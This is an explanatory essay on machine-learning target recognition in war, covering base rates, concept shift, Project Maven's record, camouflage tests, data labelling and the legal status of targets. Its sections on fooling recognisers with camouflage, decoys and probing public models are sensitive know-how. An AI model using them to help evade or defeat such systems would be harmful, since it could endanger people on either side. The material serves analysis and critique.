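A hypothetical recogniser flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road near the front, 20% of the vehicles are military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the 2,000 military ones produce 1,800 correct alerts and the 8,000 civilian ones produce 400 false alerts, so 1,800 of the 2,200 alerts, or about 82%, are correct.

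The army then moves the drone to a road far behind the front, where only 1% of the vehicles are military. Out of 10,000 vehicles, the 100 military ones produce 90 correct alerts and the 9,900 civilian ones produce 495 false alerts. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, about 15%. An analyst who learned to trust the software on the first road would be wrong to trust it here.

If π is the share of vehicles that are military, the general formula is:

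share of alerts that are right = 0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)]

Raising the detection rate hardly helps on the emptier road. Even if the recogniser flagged every military vehicle, only 17% of its alerts would be correct. For 82% to be correct again, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. At the original rates, false alerts outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than one vehicle in nineteen is military, which is probably true of most roads in most wars.

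This is the easiest kind of shift to correct, because it needs no new pictures. The software can convert a probability into odds and multiply them by the ratio of the new odds of meeting a military vehicle to the old ones. On the first road, an alert has odds of 4.5 to 1 of being right. The odds that any given vehicle is military drop from 1:4 to 1:99, so:

4.5 × (1/99) / (1/4) ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%

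The correction needs an estimate of how many military vehicles use the new road, which may be what the drone was sent to measure.

Published figures on Project Maven rarely separate the detection rate from the share of alerts that are correct. A 2017 report, reposted by UAS Vision, said software analysing drone video in the Middle East identified objects correctly about 60% of the time at first and about 80% after a little over a week of updates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The trials may have differed, but both figures could also be true of the same system, because a recogniser that identifies most real objects correctly can still produce mostly false alerts if it searches enough empty ground.

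*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres leaves analysts with a thousand false detections to reject, however many real vehicles it also finds.

### When a familiar truck becomes a weapon

Suppose that an army begins to mount rocket launchers on a common civilian truck and covers them with the usual canvas. Before the war, one truck of this model in a thousand carried weapons, and now one in five does. The trucks look the same as before, but the right answer has changed:

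p_use(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x)

Researchers call this concept shift. It is hard to notice because the truck looks the same in the pictures. The recogniser gives it the same score as last year, and software that looks for unusual inputs finds none. Rerunning the old test would also give the same good result, because its labels date from when the truck was harmless. Somebody has to learn from another source, such as a captured vehicle or a radio intercept, that the labels are out of date.

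New labels alone won't solve the problem if the weapons stay under the canvas. From the picture, a recogniser can at best estimate a 20% chance that the truck is armed. If it labels every such truck civilian, it misses all the launchers, and if it labels every one military, four out of five alerts are false. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as where the truck has been or how much it weighs.

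Some recognisers are trained on labels that can go out of date. In *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025) trained networks to sort 1,066 images of armoured vehicles into "friend" and "foe". They labelled all Western-made equipment "friend" and all equipment from the former Warsaw Pact "foe". The best network classified 91% of a small test set correctly. These labels record where a vehicle was made, but Parrish and colleagues point out that armies now sell vehicles across those old lines and use civilian vehicles in military operations. A Soviet-designed tank in Ukrainian service would count as a foe, and the test would mark that answer as correct.

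Damage can have a similar effect. The review *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Part of the difficulty is that a tank without a turret has a different outline. The right label also depends on how it will be used. An intelligence analyst counting losses wants the wreck labelled "tank", but an officer looking for something to attack does not.

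### Objects that were never in the training data

A new type of vehicle has a probability of zero in the training data and a probability above zero in use:

p_train(y = new) = 0, but p_use(y = new) > 0

Because of the closed-set assumption, a recogniser must give the newcomer one of the names it knows. Every such answer is wrong, which puts a floor under its error:

error in use ≥ share of objects that belong to new classes

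If 8% of the vehicles on a road are of a type missing from the training data, a recogniser will misidentify at least 8% of the vehicles, even if it identifies every other type correctly.

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, give a hypothetical example of how buyers can overlook this. A start-up wins a contract for a radar model that detects small drones because the model performs best in both urban and rural tests. The tests vary the surroundings but not the type of drone, and the company doesn't mention that it trained the model only on fixed-wing drones. A security officer later relies on the system at a large public event, and it misses the attackers' drone, which has rotors.

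Whether an object counts as new depends on how people define the classes. If the classes are "fixed-wing drone" and "bird", a drone with rotors belongs to neither. If one class is simply "drone", the drone with rotors belongs to it, and a good model has some chance of classifying it correctly even though it looks unfamiliar. This may be one reason why CLIP did well on two of the Ukrainian videos, where the options were functions instead of exact types. But a broad label such as "military truck" is less useful to a commander who needs to know whether the truck carries rockets or food.

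### The domain-adaptation bound

Theory can put a ceiling on the damage from some of these changes. The bound that Kouw and Loog report is a version of a result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that chooses between two classes:

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

The error in the new conditions is at most the error in the old ones, plus the joint error λ, plus half the divergence d. Any two models disagree on some share of the old pictures and some share of the new ones. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all possible pairs of models.

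The proof is short. Call the model with the lowest combined error h*. On the new pictures, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new pictures is at most ½d above their rate on the old ones. On the old pictures, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives:

e_new(h) ≤ e_new(h*) + ½ d + e_old(h) + e_old(h*)

The two errors of h* together make λ.

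Suppose a recogniser has a 1% error rate on summer pictures, and two candidate models disagree on 2% of summer pictures and 30% of winter ones. Half the divergence is then at least 28 percentage points. If λ is 3%, the bound is at least 32%. The actual winter error might still be 2%, because the bound is only an upper limit. For very flexible networks, the bound is often too high to be useful, since some pair of them will agree on nearly all the old pictures and disagree on nearly all the new ones.

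Similar pictures don't guarantee a low error either. When the canvas-covered trucks start carrying rockets, the divergence can be zero while λ rises, and nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new conditions. The bound also assumes that the classes stay the same, so it doesn't cover new types of vehicle. It applies to the average error in one fixed set of new conditions, and an enemy who later changes tactics creates another set.

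Kuntz (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the US Defense Department lacks tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and that this threatens both military effectiveness and compliance with the law of war.

### Maven in new places

In field reports, several conditions usually change at once. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, though the review doesn't define "success rate". The background behind people had changed from dusty yellow ground to thick green jungle. This is a plausible cause of the drop, but the people, their clothes and the drones' flying height may have changed too.

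The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps compared Maven with human analysts. Bloomberg obtained the results, and two summaries of its reporting differ slightly. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps's analysts 84% of the time, and Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts. Nordot gives the same percentages for recognising a tank and adds that Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Neither summary reports how many pictures the testers used or how they chose them. Newer figures for the same comparison do not appear to be public.

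The snow result fits Manson's account in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She says that when the war in Ukraine began in February 2022, the Maven team's software wasn't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The terrain, weather and targets had all changed since Afghanistan, and presumably so had the share of vehicles that were military. The 30% figure can't be attributed to snow alone unless the testers compared pictures of the same vehicles with and without snow, and neither summary mentions such a comparison.

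After the poor start, the team gathered satellite images of the Russian column outside Kyiv and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. Kraus reports that by May, after some early technical difficulties, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians with Maven's help, and that it passed on 267 on its busiest day. These figures don't measure accuracy, and people reviewed what the software found. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that learned recognisers are useless outside the conditions they were trained for. In this case, adapting to the new conditions seems to have taken the Americans a few months and a great deal of work.

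Automatic target recognition has a worse record aboard autonomous drones. Manson says it has not been successful on the American drones she investigated, although some algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She mostly blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so the episode is weak evidence about distribution shift.

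### Opponents who choose the conditions

An opponent may hide vehicles in a particular way because it fools the recogniser, whereas the weather changes regardless of the recogniser's weaknesses. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, saw this deliberate adaptation as one of the largest obstacles to using machine learning in battle. Each side watches the other and adapts, but large networks then took days to train, so retraining could lag behind an opponent's changes.

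The clearest measurement of camouflage's effect comes from another TNO study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds objects, names them correctly and draws tight boxes round them. For the seven types that they could also find in camouflage, the detector scored 86.6 on photographs without camouflage and 56.8 on 303 real photographs with it. It scored lowest on vehicles covered with branches and leaves, at 54.1, compared with 60.4 for netting and 75.4 for multispectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface but leave most of its outline visible.

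These were mostly close-up pictures from ground level, in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The detector's difficulty was telling one tank from another. A drone looking down from a kilometre away first has to detect a vehicle under the branches, and the study doesn't measure that.

Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures. The score on real camouflage rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss, and performance on uncovered vehicles held steady. Even drawing plain black bars across the training pictures instead raised the score to 62.6. Detectors may do better still when their training data include real camouflage. In an earlier Chinese study, *Research on Camouflaged Human Target Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reached a mean average precision of 94% on camouflaged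 soldiers, although their detector still missed about one in seven. Its training and test images came from the same collection, so the camouflage was familiar.

Both results depend on the trainers knowing what kind of camouflage to expect. In the TNO study, the edited pictures raised the detector's score for foliage from 54.1 to 74.2, while its score for multispectral covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9 (a small change, given how much the training runs varied). Foliage had been the best way to hide from the first detector, but multispectral covers worked slightly better against the improved one.

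For this reason, average accuracy can mislead a commander badly. Suppose crews hide vehicles in three ways, which account for shares q₁, q₂ and q₃ of the cases and cause errors at rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. The average error is:

q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + q₃e₃

If the recogniser's error rates for the three methods are 2%, 3% and 40%, and those methods made up 60%, 38% and 2% of past cases, its average error is about 3%. The enemy decides those shares, but the tester treats them as fixed. If every crew switches to the third method, the error rises to 40% even though the recogniser hasn't changed. Against an informed opponent who can choose freely, the relevant number is the highest of the three error rates.

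Alblas and colleagues found this kind of spread in tests on 289 Ukrainian images, which they sorted into groups by appearance. Overall accuracy was about 78%, but it ranged from 100% in two groups to 44% in the group that came almost entirely from the poor-quality video. Smoke, dusk and distance also degrade images, and an opponent can exploit them even though it can't choose the camera.

Attacks can lower a recogniser's detection rate by removing the vehicles it is good at finding. Suppose there are 100 launchers, half in the open and half under nets, and the recogniser finds 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 60 in all. If the army destroys all 60, 5 launchers remain in the open and 35 under nets. The next search finds 4.5 of the first and 10.5 of the second on average, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 37.5% even though no crew has changed its behaviour. Surviving crews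 will probably also notice who survived and copy them, which they can do without understanding the software.

A more capable opponent can study the model directly. Feldman and colleagues warned that anyone can download a public model and look for inputs it gets wrong. Adapting such a model to military use typically changes only a small part of it, so many of its weaknesses are likely to remain. The warning applies to much current work, since CLIP and the detector Stein and colleagues started from are both public.

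Decoys add false targets. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to the sensor and there are as many decoys as launchers, half of the "launcher" alerts are wrong. More training on the same kind of picture can't help, because decoys and launchers produce the same input and only the label differs. The attacker needs something else that tells them apart, such as heat, movement or a radar return, and the defender can then try to imitate that too.

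Deception also burdens the defender. Crews need time to put up nets and take them down, an altered vehicle may be slower or harder to maintain, and a launcher that never leaves its barn can't fire. A recogniser that forces the enemy to hide all day may therefore be useful even if it rarely finds anything, which is another reason not to judge it by its detection rate alone.

### The same changes mislead people

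Human observers also learn under one set of conditions and work under another. Parrish and colleagues note that soldiers could once tell enemy vehicles from friendly ones fairly easily by eye, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact built vehicles with distinctive outlines. International sales have made a vehicle's outline a less reliable sign of which side it belongs to, for soldiers as well as for software.

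Expectations can mislead people even when the machine is right. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Parrish and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the captain took it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a later case in which a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The system's American crew fired, killing both men in the jet. The RAF inquiry blamed several factors, including how the system classified targets and the rules for firing. Neither case involved a modern learned recogniser, but they show that people can make their own errors or act on the machine's.

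Outdated information causes similar errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports on a 2026 strike on a school, for which American investigators considered US forces likely responsible. The military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and the article links this failure to ageing target databases. A better image recogniser might not have helped, because a school can look much like any other building from above.

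Direct comparisons of people and software have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a neural network outperformed a human at detecting targets, while in the Army's comparison the analysts beat Maven. The published Army figures don't include the analysts' score in snow, which is the most important number for understanding the effect of changed conditions. If the analysts fell from 84% to 75% while Maven fell to 30%, then people cope with snow far better than the software did. If they fell to 35%, the pictures were bad, and replacing the software with analysts would gain little.

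People and software also differ in speed. The Modern War Institute (2026), at West Point, concludes that algorithms can be better than people at recognising objects on a large scale, but not necessarily more accurate. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During another operation, according to Kraus, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. These are single successes that someone chose to report, so they can't show how often the software does better. But they do suggest that people and software miss different things. If so, comparing their average scores understates the benefit of using both.

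The corps may already be able to fill this gap. According to AFCEA, a defence electronics association, General Cogbill said in 2024 that its staff test and adjust the algorithms every 90 days, watching analysts check the software's answers one at a time. Testing the same vehicles with and without snow in one of those sessions, and recording both the analysts' and the software's mistakes, would show how much of the winter drop in performance is due to the model.

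## What people do when they train targeting models

To compare analysts and software in snow, somebody has to establish what each picture really shows. Training a recogniser requires the same work for far more pictures. Much of this work is dull, but some of it effectively determines what the weapon or the analyst's screen will identify as a target.

### Choosing the classes and the footage

Developers start by listing the classes a recogniser should identify, because it can only give answers from that list. Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, describes a project on video of a US Air Force waterway. In one clip, a widely used public detector missed a jet ski in the foreground and found a vessel in the background, which it could label only as "boat". Scale wrote a new list covering every class of vessel in the footage, and its labellers used it to mark about 88,000 objects. A navy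 has good reason to want "jet ski" on the list because, according to *Point, click, destroy*, the United States has built jet skis packed with explosives.

A model with one class called "truck" can't distinguish a fuel tanker from a bread van. Splitting trucks into forty classes allows finer distinctions, but the model then needs examples of all forty, and labellers will confuse more of them. Somebody also has to decide how to label awkward cases, such as a trailer without its lorry or a vehicle with only its bonnet showing, and add those decisions to the labellers' guidelines.

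Labelling guidelines can matter as much as official policy. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, Bode and Huelss (2024) argue that people who design and use AI out of public view create norms (shared ideas of what is appropriate) long before diplomats debate them. For example, a guideline to label any adult carrying a long object as an "armed person" would affect how analysts see thousands of farmers with spades, and probably no court or parliament would ever read it.

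Next, people choose footage, if any exists. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine-hunting algorithm, it found that the Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after every mission. The Navy handed over the data after some resistance, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, buoys and other sources. One defence official told Manson that the Americans watch China's armed forces almost constantly to get training data.

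The Japan Times (2024) reported that by December 2024 one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected 2 million hours of drone video from more than 15,000 crews. Ukraine's defence ministry has also built Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. In September 2026 the ministry opened the platform to British companies. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect people who are still fighting, and the British companies can't download it. The delay seems sensible, but it means that outsiders train models on data from conditions that may already have changed. Russia's defence ministry now offers drone developers a similar service, according to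 Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

Even a huge archive of footage is a biased sample, because crews fly where they expect to find the enemy and when the weather allows. Quiet roads and thick fog are probably underrepresented. A model trained on this footage will tend to overestimate how common tanks are, and this base-rate error produces mostly false alerts on an empty road.

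### Half a million hours of video

A labeller draws a tight rectangle around each object in a frame, picks its class from a list and moves to the next frame. In October 2017, Google sent overhead images for Project Maven to CrowdFlower, a company that split such jobs among online workers. The Intercept (2019) reported that sites of this kind paid as little as $1 an hour, and that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. The labelling began to show results within about a month, as engineers wrote better guidelines, so the workers' instructions seem to have mattered as well as their numbers.

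The work has since become an industry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US government, took over much of Maven in 2022. Two years later, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract to date, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years. Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* (2024) compared this with the estimated $800 million spent worldwide on data labelling in 2022. The comparison makes Sequoia look a little larger than it is, because its ceiling works out at about $100 million a year and also covers language processing and office automation.

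Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia start-up founded in 2020, won the contract in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Its partners include the arms maker BAE Systems and the satellite company Vantor, as Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports.

In June 2026 the same company offered approved American, Ukrainian and NATO users a new collection for training models, with more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Peter Kant, saying the footage covers "every weather condition, every terrain type". Kant is selling the data, and Ukraine has no jungle like the terrain that may have caused Maven to fail in the Philippines.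 He said the footage was already labelled and checked, but did not disclose its sources. The article also doesn't give the number of labelled frames, which almost entirely determines the cost.

Suppose people label one frame per second and spend ten seconds on each:

500,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.8 billion frames

1.8 billion × 10 seconds = 18 billion seconds = 5 million hours of work

This work would occupy 2,500 people for a year, at 2,000 hours each. It would cost $5 million at $1 an hour, or $250 million at an assumed $50 an hour for a specialist with a security clearance. The higher figure is more than a third of Sequoia's ceiling. The $1 rate is mostly unavailable for military pictures because secrecy restricts the work to approved people. A frame that shows a convoy would probably also take more than ten seconds.

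Labelling one frame in a thousand would take only 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. But the labelled frames would be 16 minutes and 40 seconds apart, so a launcher that crosses the camera's view in 30 seconds would have a 3% chance of appearing in one. If launchers appear in one frame in 10,000, about 180 of the 1.8 million labelled frames would show a launcher. Training a single Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

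The true cost lies between these extremes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so nobody needs to label all 1.8 billion, and software can carry a box from one frame to the next for a person to check. Labelling Ukraine's 5 million frames at ten seconds each would have taken about 14,000 hours, or a year's work for seven people, which is cheap by military standards. Finding the few frames worth a person's time is more expensive.

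### Labelling where the model is least certain

Active learning is a way to find those frames. A half-trained model scores the unlabelled pictures, and a program sends people the ones on which the scores are least decisive. A common measure of indecision is entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. If the model gives "launcher" and "civilian lorry" 0.50 each for one picture, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives them 0.02 and 0.98 for another, the entropy is about 0.10. The program sends only the first picture to a labeller.

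This usually saves work, because a label that confirms a confident answer barely changes the weights. As with the T-72, the slope for the correct class is its probability minus one, so it is −0.02 at a probability of 0.98 and −0.50 at 0.50.

But if the lorry that scored 0.98 is really a launcher under canvas, the correct class has a probability of 0.02 and the slope is −0.98, almost the largest correction possible. Active learning skips this picture because the model is confident, although its label would improve the model more than almost any other.

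Imagine 100,000 unlabelled frames and enough money to label 1,000. In 200 of the frames there is a canvas-covered launcher that the model confidently calls a lorry. If at least 1,000 other frames have less decisive scores, no labeller will see any of the 200. A random choice of 1,000 frames would contain two of them on average, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A team could compromise by choosing 800 frames by uncertainty and 200 at random, but its chance of catching one of the launchers would be only 33%. Engineers can also train several models and label the pictures that the models classify differently. This works if the models have different gaps, but models trained on the same pre-war pictures will probably all classify the lorry as harmless.

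A labeller who does see the lorry may not recognise it either. An analyst who has read a report about rockets under canvas can help by looking for that model of lorry. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes this role in general terms: people join the learning phase when data are scarce or events are rare, and supply expert knowledge that the algorithm can't acquire by itself. This is a better argument for human trainers than the need for people to draw boxes, because the analyst adds a fact that isn't in the archive.

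### Disagreements and wrong labels

People draw different boxes and choose different names, so careful projects have several people label the same frame. If each of three labellers independently makes a mistake on 10% of frames with two possible answers, the majority is wrong on:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Using three labellers takes three times the labour of using one, and a majority vote helps only when their mistakes are independent. If the canvas fools one labeller, it will probably fool the other two, and all three will agree on the wrong label.

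Raw agreement can make labellers look better than they are. Suppose two people each mark 10% of vehicles as military and give the same answer for 88% of all vehicles. If they had marked vehicles at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

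A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In this example, when one labeller marks a vehicle as military, the other agrees only 40% of the time.

When annotators disagree about a label, the supervisor's response should depend on the reason. If one of them overlooked a gun barrel, a second look settles it. If they disagree about whether a burnt-out tank is a "tank", the labelling guideline needs to cover that case. But if the vehicle is a grey smudge that 70% of experts would call a lorry and 30% a launcher, any single answer contradicts at least 30% of them, so no amount of training can get a model's error rate against their labels below 30% on images like that.

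Random label errors do surprisingly little damage in training. Say labellers give the wrong one of two answers at a rate ε, whatever the picture shows. If η is the true chance that a vehicle with this appearance is military, the chance that its label is "military" is:

(1 − 2ε)η + ε

If labellers flip a random 10% of yes-or-no labels (ε = 0.1), an object with a 90% chance of being a launcher has an 82% chance of being labelled one, while a 50% chance stays at 50%. The more likely answer remains more likely, so a model can still learn the right rule, but it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times here. Consistent errors are worse. If labellers mark every canvas-covered lorry as a launcher, the model learns to do the same, and more labels from the same people only increase its confidence.

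Wrong labels do more harm in testing than in training, especially for rare targets. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the rest are lorries, and labellers get 99% of each right. They correctly mark 99 launchers but also mark 99 of the 9,900 lorries as launchers, so half of the "launcher" labels are wrong. A perfect recogniser would appear to miss half of the launchers, and a manager might reject it in favour of a worse model that copies the labellers' mistakes.

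Such error rates are realistic. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, in ten widely used test sets. No such estimate appears to be public for Maven or Avengers Labs. Without one, a claimed error rate below 1% means little, because nobody can measure a 1% error rate when 3% of the labels are wrong.

### Reviewing errors and accepting a model

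Once a model is running, people review its mistakes and look for causes. Maven's first algorithms made many mistakes. In Somalia in 2017 they identified clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The way to fix the cloud errors is probably to add more training images of sky with no labelled objects. Other mistakes turn out to be the labeller's, or come from an object that isn't on the class list, and these need a different fix.

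Reviewers can find false alarms easily because the software draws a box around each one, but to find missed targets, somebody must search the video where it drew nothing. This makes detection rates hard to interpret. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Calculating that percentage requires a count of all the targets, and the ministry doesn't explain how it got one. Suppose there were 1,000 targets, people found 800, and the software found 560 of those. Its measured detection rate would be 70%. If it found only 40 of the other 200, which were presumably better hidden, its real detection rate would be 60%.

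Somebody then has to decide whether the model is good enough to use. Kraus reports that Maven's managers met their 2017 deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia, but the special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found, but only with a contractor's help, that it sometimes picked out people and vehicles for them. In 2021–22 the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine.

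No accuracy figure can settle this decision alone, because it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the model's probabilities are reliable, flagging an object makes sense when:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

On an analyst's screen, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the software should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being a launcher. In a munition that attacks whatever it flags, a false alarm can kill the driver of a timber lorry. If the designers consider that 99 times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 99%. The same trained model can therefore be good enough for the screen but unacceptable in the munition. People have to judge how bad each error is, because labelled frames don't show how many missed launchers a driver's life is worth.

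### Teaching by demonstration, intervention and evaluation

Labels suit single pictures but are a clumsy way to teach a machine a task that takes several minutes, such as landing a drone. From about 2018, the US Army Research Laboratory worked on ways for soldiers who aren't programmers to teach machines by demonstrating a task, correcting the machine's actions and judging how well it did.

In learning from demonstration, a person performs the task while a program records each situation and the action the person took. A network then learns to predict the action from the situation, using the same loss as a recogniser. This method creates its own distribution shift. A small steering error puts the drone somewhere the demonstrator never flew. The network has no examples from there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

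In training by intervention, the machine acts while a person watches and takes over when something is about to go wrong. The program records each correction, so the new examples come from situations the machine actually gets into.

Evaluation asks less of the teacher, who only signals "good" or "bad". The laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin tested this in 2018 with Deep TAMER, which trains a network to predict the person's feedback:

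loss = (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

The program then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. After 15 minutes of feedback from a person, it played the Atari game *Bowling* better than people did. A person can therefore train a program to exceed the person's skill, at least when judging an action is easier than performing it.

The laboratory's Cycle-of-Learning combined these methods in the order a human instructor might use them: demonstration, intervention, feedback, and then practice by trial and error. In a 2019 test of the first two stages, people taught a simulated quadcopter to land using images from its downward-facing camera. For the same human effort, demonstrations plus interventions produced more successful landings than demonstrations alone, and needed 32% less data on average to reach that performance.

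These are old results on small tasks, and neither involved recognising a target. The general approach worked well elsewhere. Companies came to train chatbots by having people compare two answers, a form of evaluation. By 2024 the laboratory's researchers were using language models to draft battle plans in a simulator and revise them after a commander's comments.

Anyone could also see whether the pins fell in both tests, but in targeting the teacher may never find out whether the feedback was right.

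These methods have rough equivalents in an analyst's work. An analyst who draws a box that the software missed is intervening, and one who clicks "reject" is evaluating. Clicking is quicker but provides much less information. With ten equally likely classes, the correct label provides log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, whereas ruling out one class provides log₂(10/9) ≈ 0.15 bits. If a project saves only rejections, its model will therefore learn slowly what the rejected objects were.

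In 2021 the laboratory's researchers proposed collecting labels without asking soldiers to label anything. If a soldier fires, a threat was probably in view, so a program could save the video from that moment as an example of a threat. If a whole squad looks at the same hedge, something may be hidden there. Tracking where soldiers look could therefore catch a newly camouflaged tank that the existing model misses. The researchers planned to take gaze data from IVAS, an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft was building for the Army. Microsoft handed that programme to the defence company Anduril in 2025.

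They also saw that the model's own scores could bias its new training labels. If the display shows how certain the software is, soldiers may fire only at targets with high scores. The new labels would then confirm what the model already recognised and add nothing about the doubtful cases, which are the ones active learning would select for labelling.

A more serious problem is that a shot doesn't prove the target was a threat. When the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, this method would have labeled the airliner a "threat" in the training data.

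### What a picture can't settle

Identifying an object as a T-72 doesn't settle whether someone may attack it, or the person standing beside it, because that is partly a legal question. The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have joined, but not the United States. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers who surrender or are put out of action by wounds are also protected. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must treat them as one. A lorry or a school can become a military objective because of its location, use or intended future use, if destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

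Many of these conditions depend on facts outside the frame. Suppose a drone films a man with a rifle beside a road at dusk. He may be a fighter, a village guard, a farmer protecting his sheep, or a soldier on his way to surrender, and all four can look almost the same in the footage. If the law permits an attack in 60 out of 100 such sightings, more labelled pictures would give a better estimate of the 60%, but, as with the canvas-covered trucks, they wouldn't show which 40 men are protected.

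Other information might establish the man's status, such as where he came from, whom he met, and whether the village has a guard. The argument therefore proves only that a collection of labelled pictures isn't enough to determine a target's status. It doesn't prove that only people can judge that status, because software can use these other facts too.

Labels of legal status can also go out of date suddenly. A ceasefire, for example, makes every "lawful target" label wrong as soon as it begins. The harm to bystanders that an attacker is allowed to accept depends on the gain expected from that particular attack, so nobody can label a vehicle with an acceptable level of harm in advance.

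It therefore seems wise to have labellers describe what they can see and to leave legal status for later. Most of the Avengers classes, such as tanks and artillery, name things that labellers can see. "Infantry" is riskier because it can include a wounded man who is no longer a lawful target. The "friend" and "foe" labels that Parrish and colleagues used go further by adding a judgement about allegiance to the training data. Any system that scores people as suspected militants, such as Israel's Lavender, does the same.

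A model learns what was typical in its training data, and Bode and Huelss warn that people who rely on it may begin to treat the typical answer as the right one. If crews in an earlier war usually treated groups of men on a road at night as hostile, labels based on their decisions would carry that habit into the model as though it were a fact about such men.

Defenders of automation can rightly reply that people judge status inconsistently too. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after people had watched the driver's car for hours and misread what they saw. Maven was not involved. Two analysts may disagree about the same man, and one analyst may decide differently at the end of a shift. A model with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same picture.

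But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it is trained on labels from people who disagree, it will learn something like their average opinion, and averaging doesn't supply information they all lacked. When the answer is visible, combining several opinions can be more accurate than any single labeller, as the three-person vote is. But more labellers don't help when the answer can't be seen, so ten people looking at a man with a rifle are no better than one at telling whether he is a village guard.

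The reply is a good reason not to treat human labels as the truth. Projects could let labellers answer "can't tell", and could record the evidence behind each judgement so that a reviewer can later tell whether the labeller made a mistake or lacked information. But the reply doesn't justify removing people from the decision about what counts as a target, because even inconsistent labels come from somebody's rule, and somebody has to answer for that rule. Methnani and colleagues argue similarly that, for control in general, having a person present isn't enough unless a decision can be traced to someone who understood the responsibility and accepted it. The online workers who labelled Maven's first pictures didn't know whom they worked for, so they could not have understood and accepted that responsibility.

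## Retraining as a systems-engineering problem

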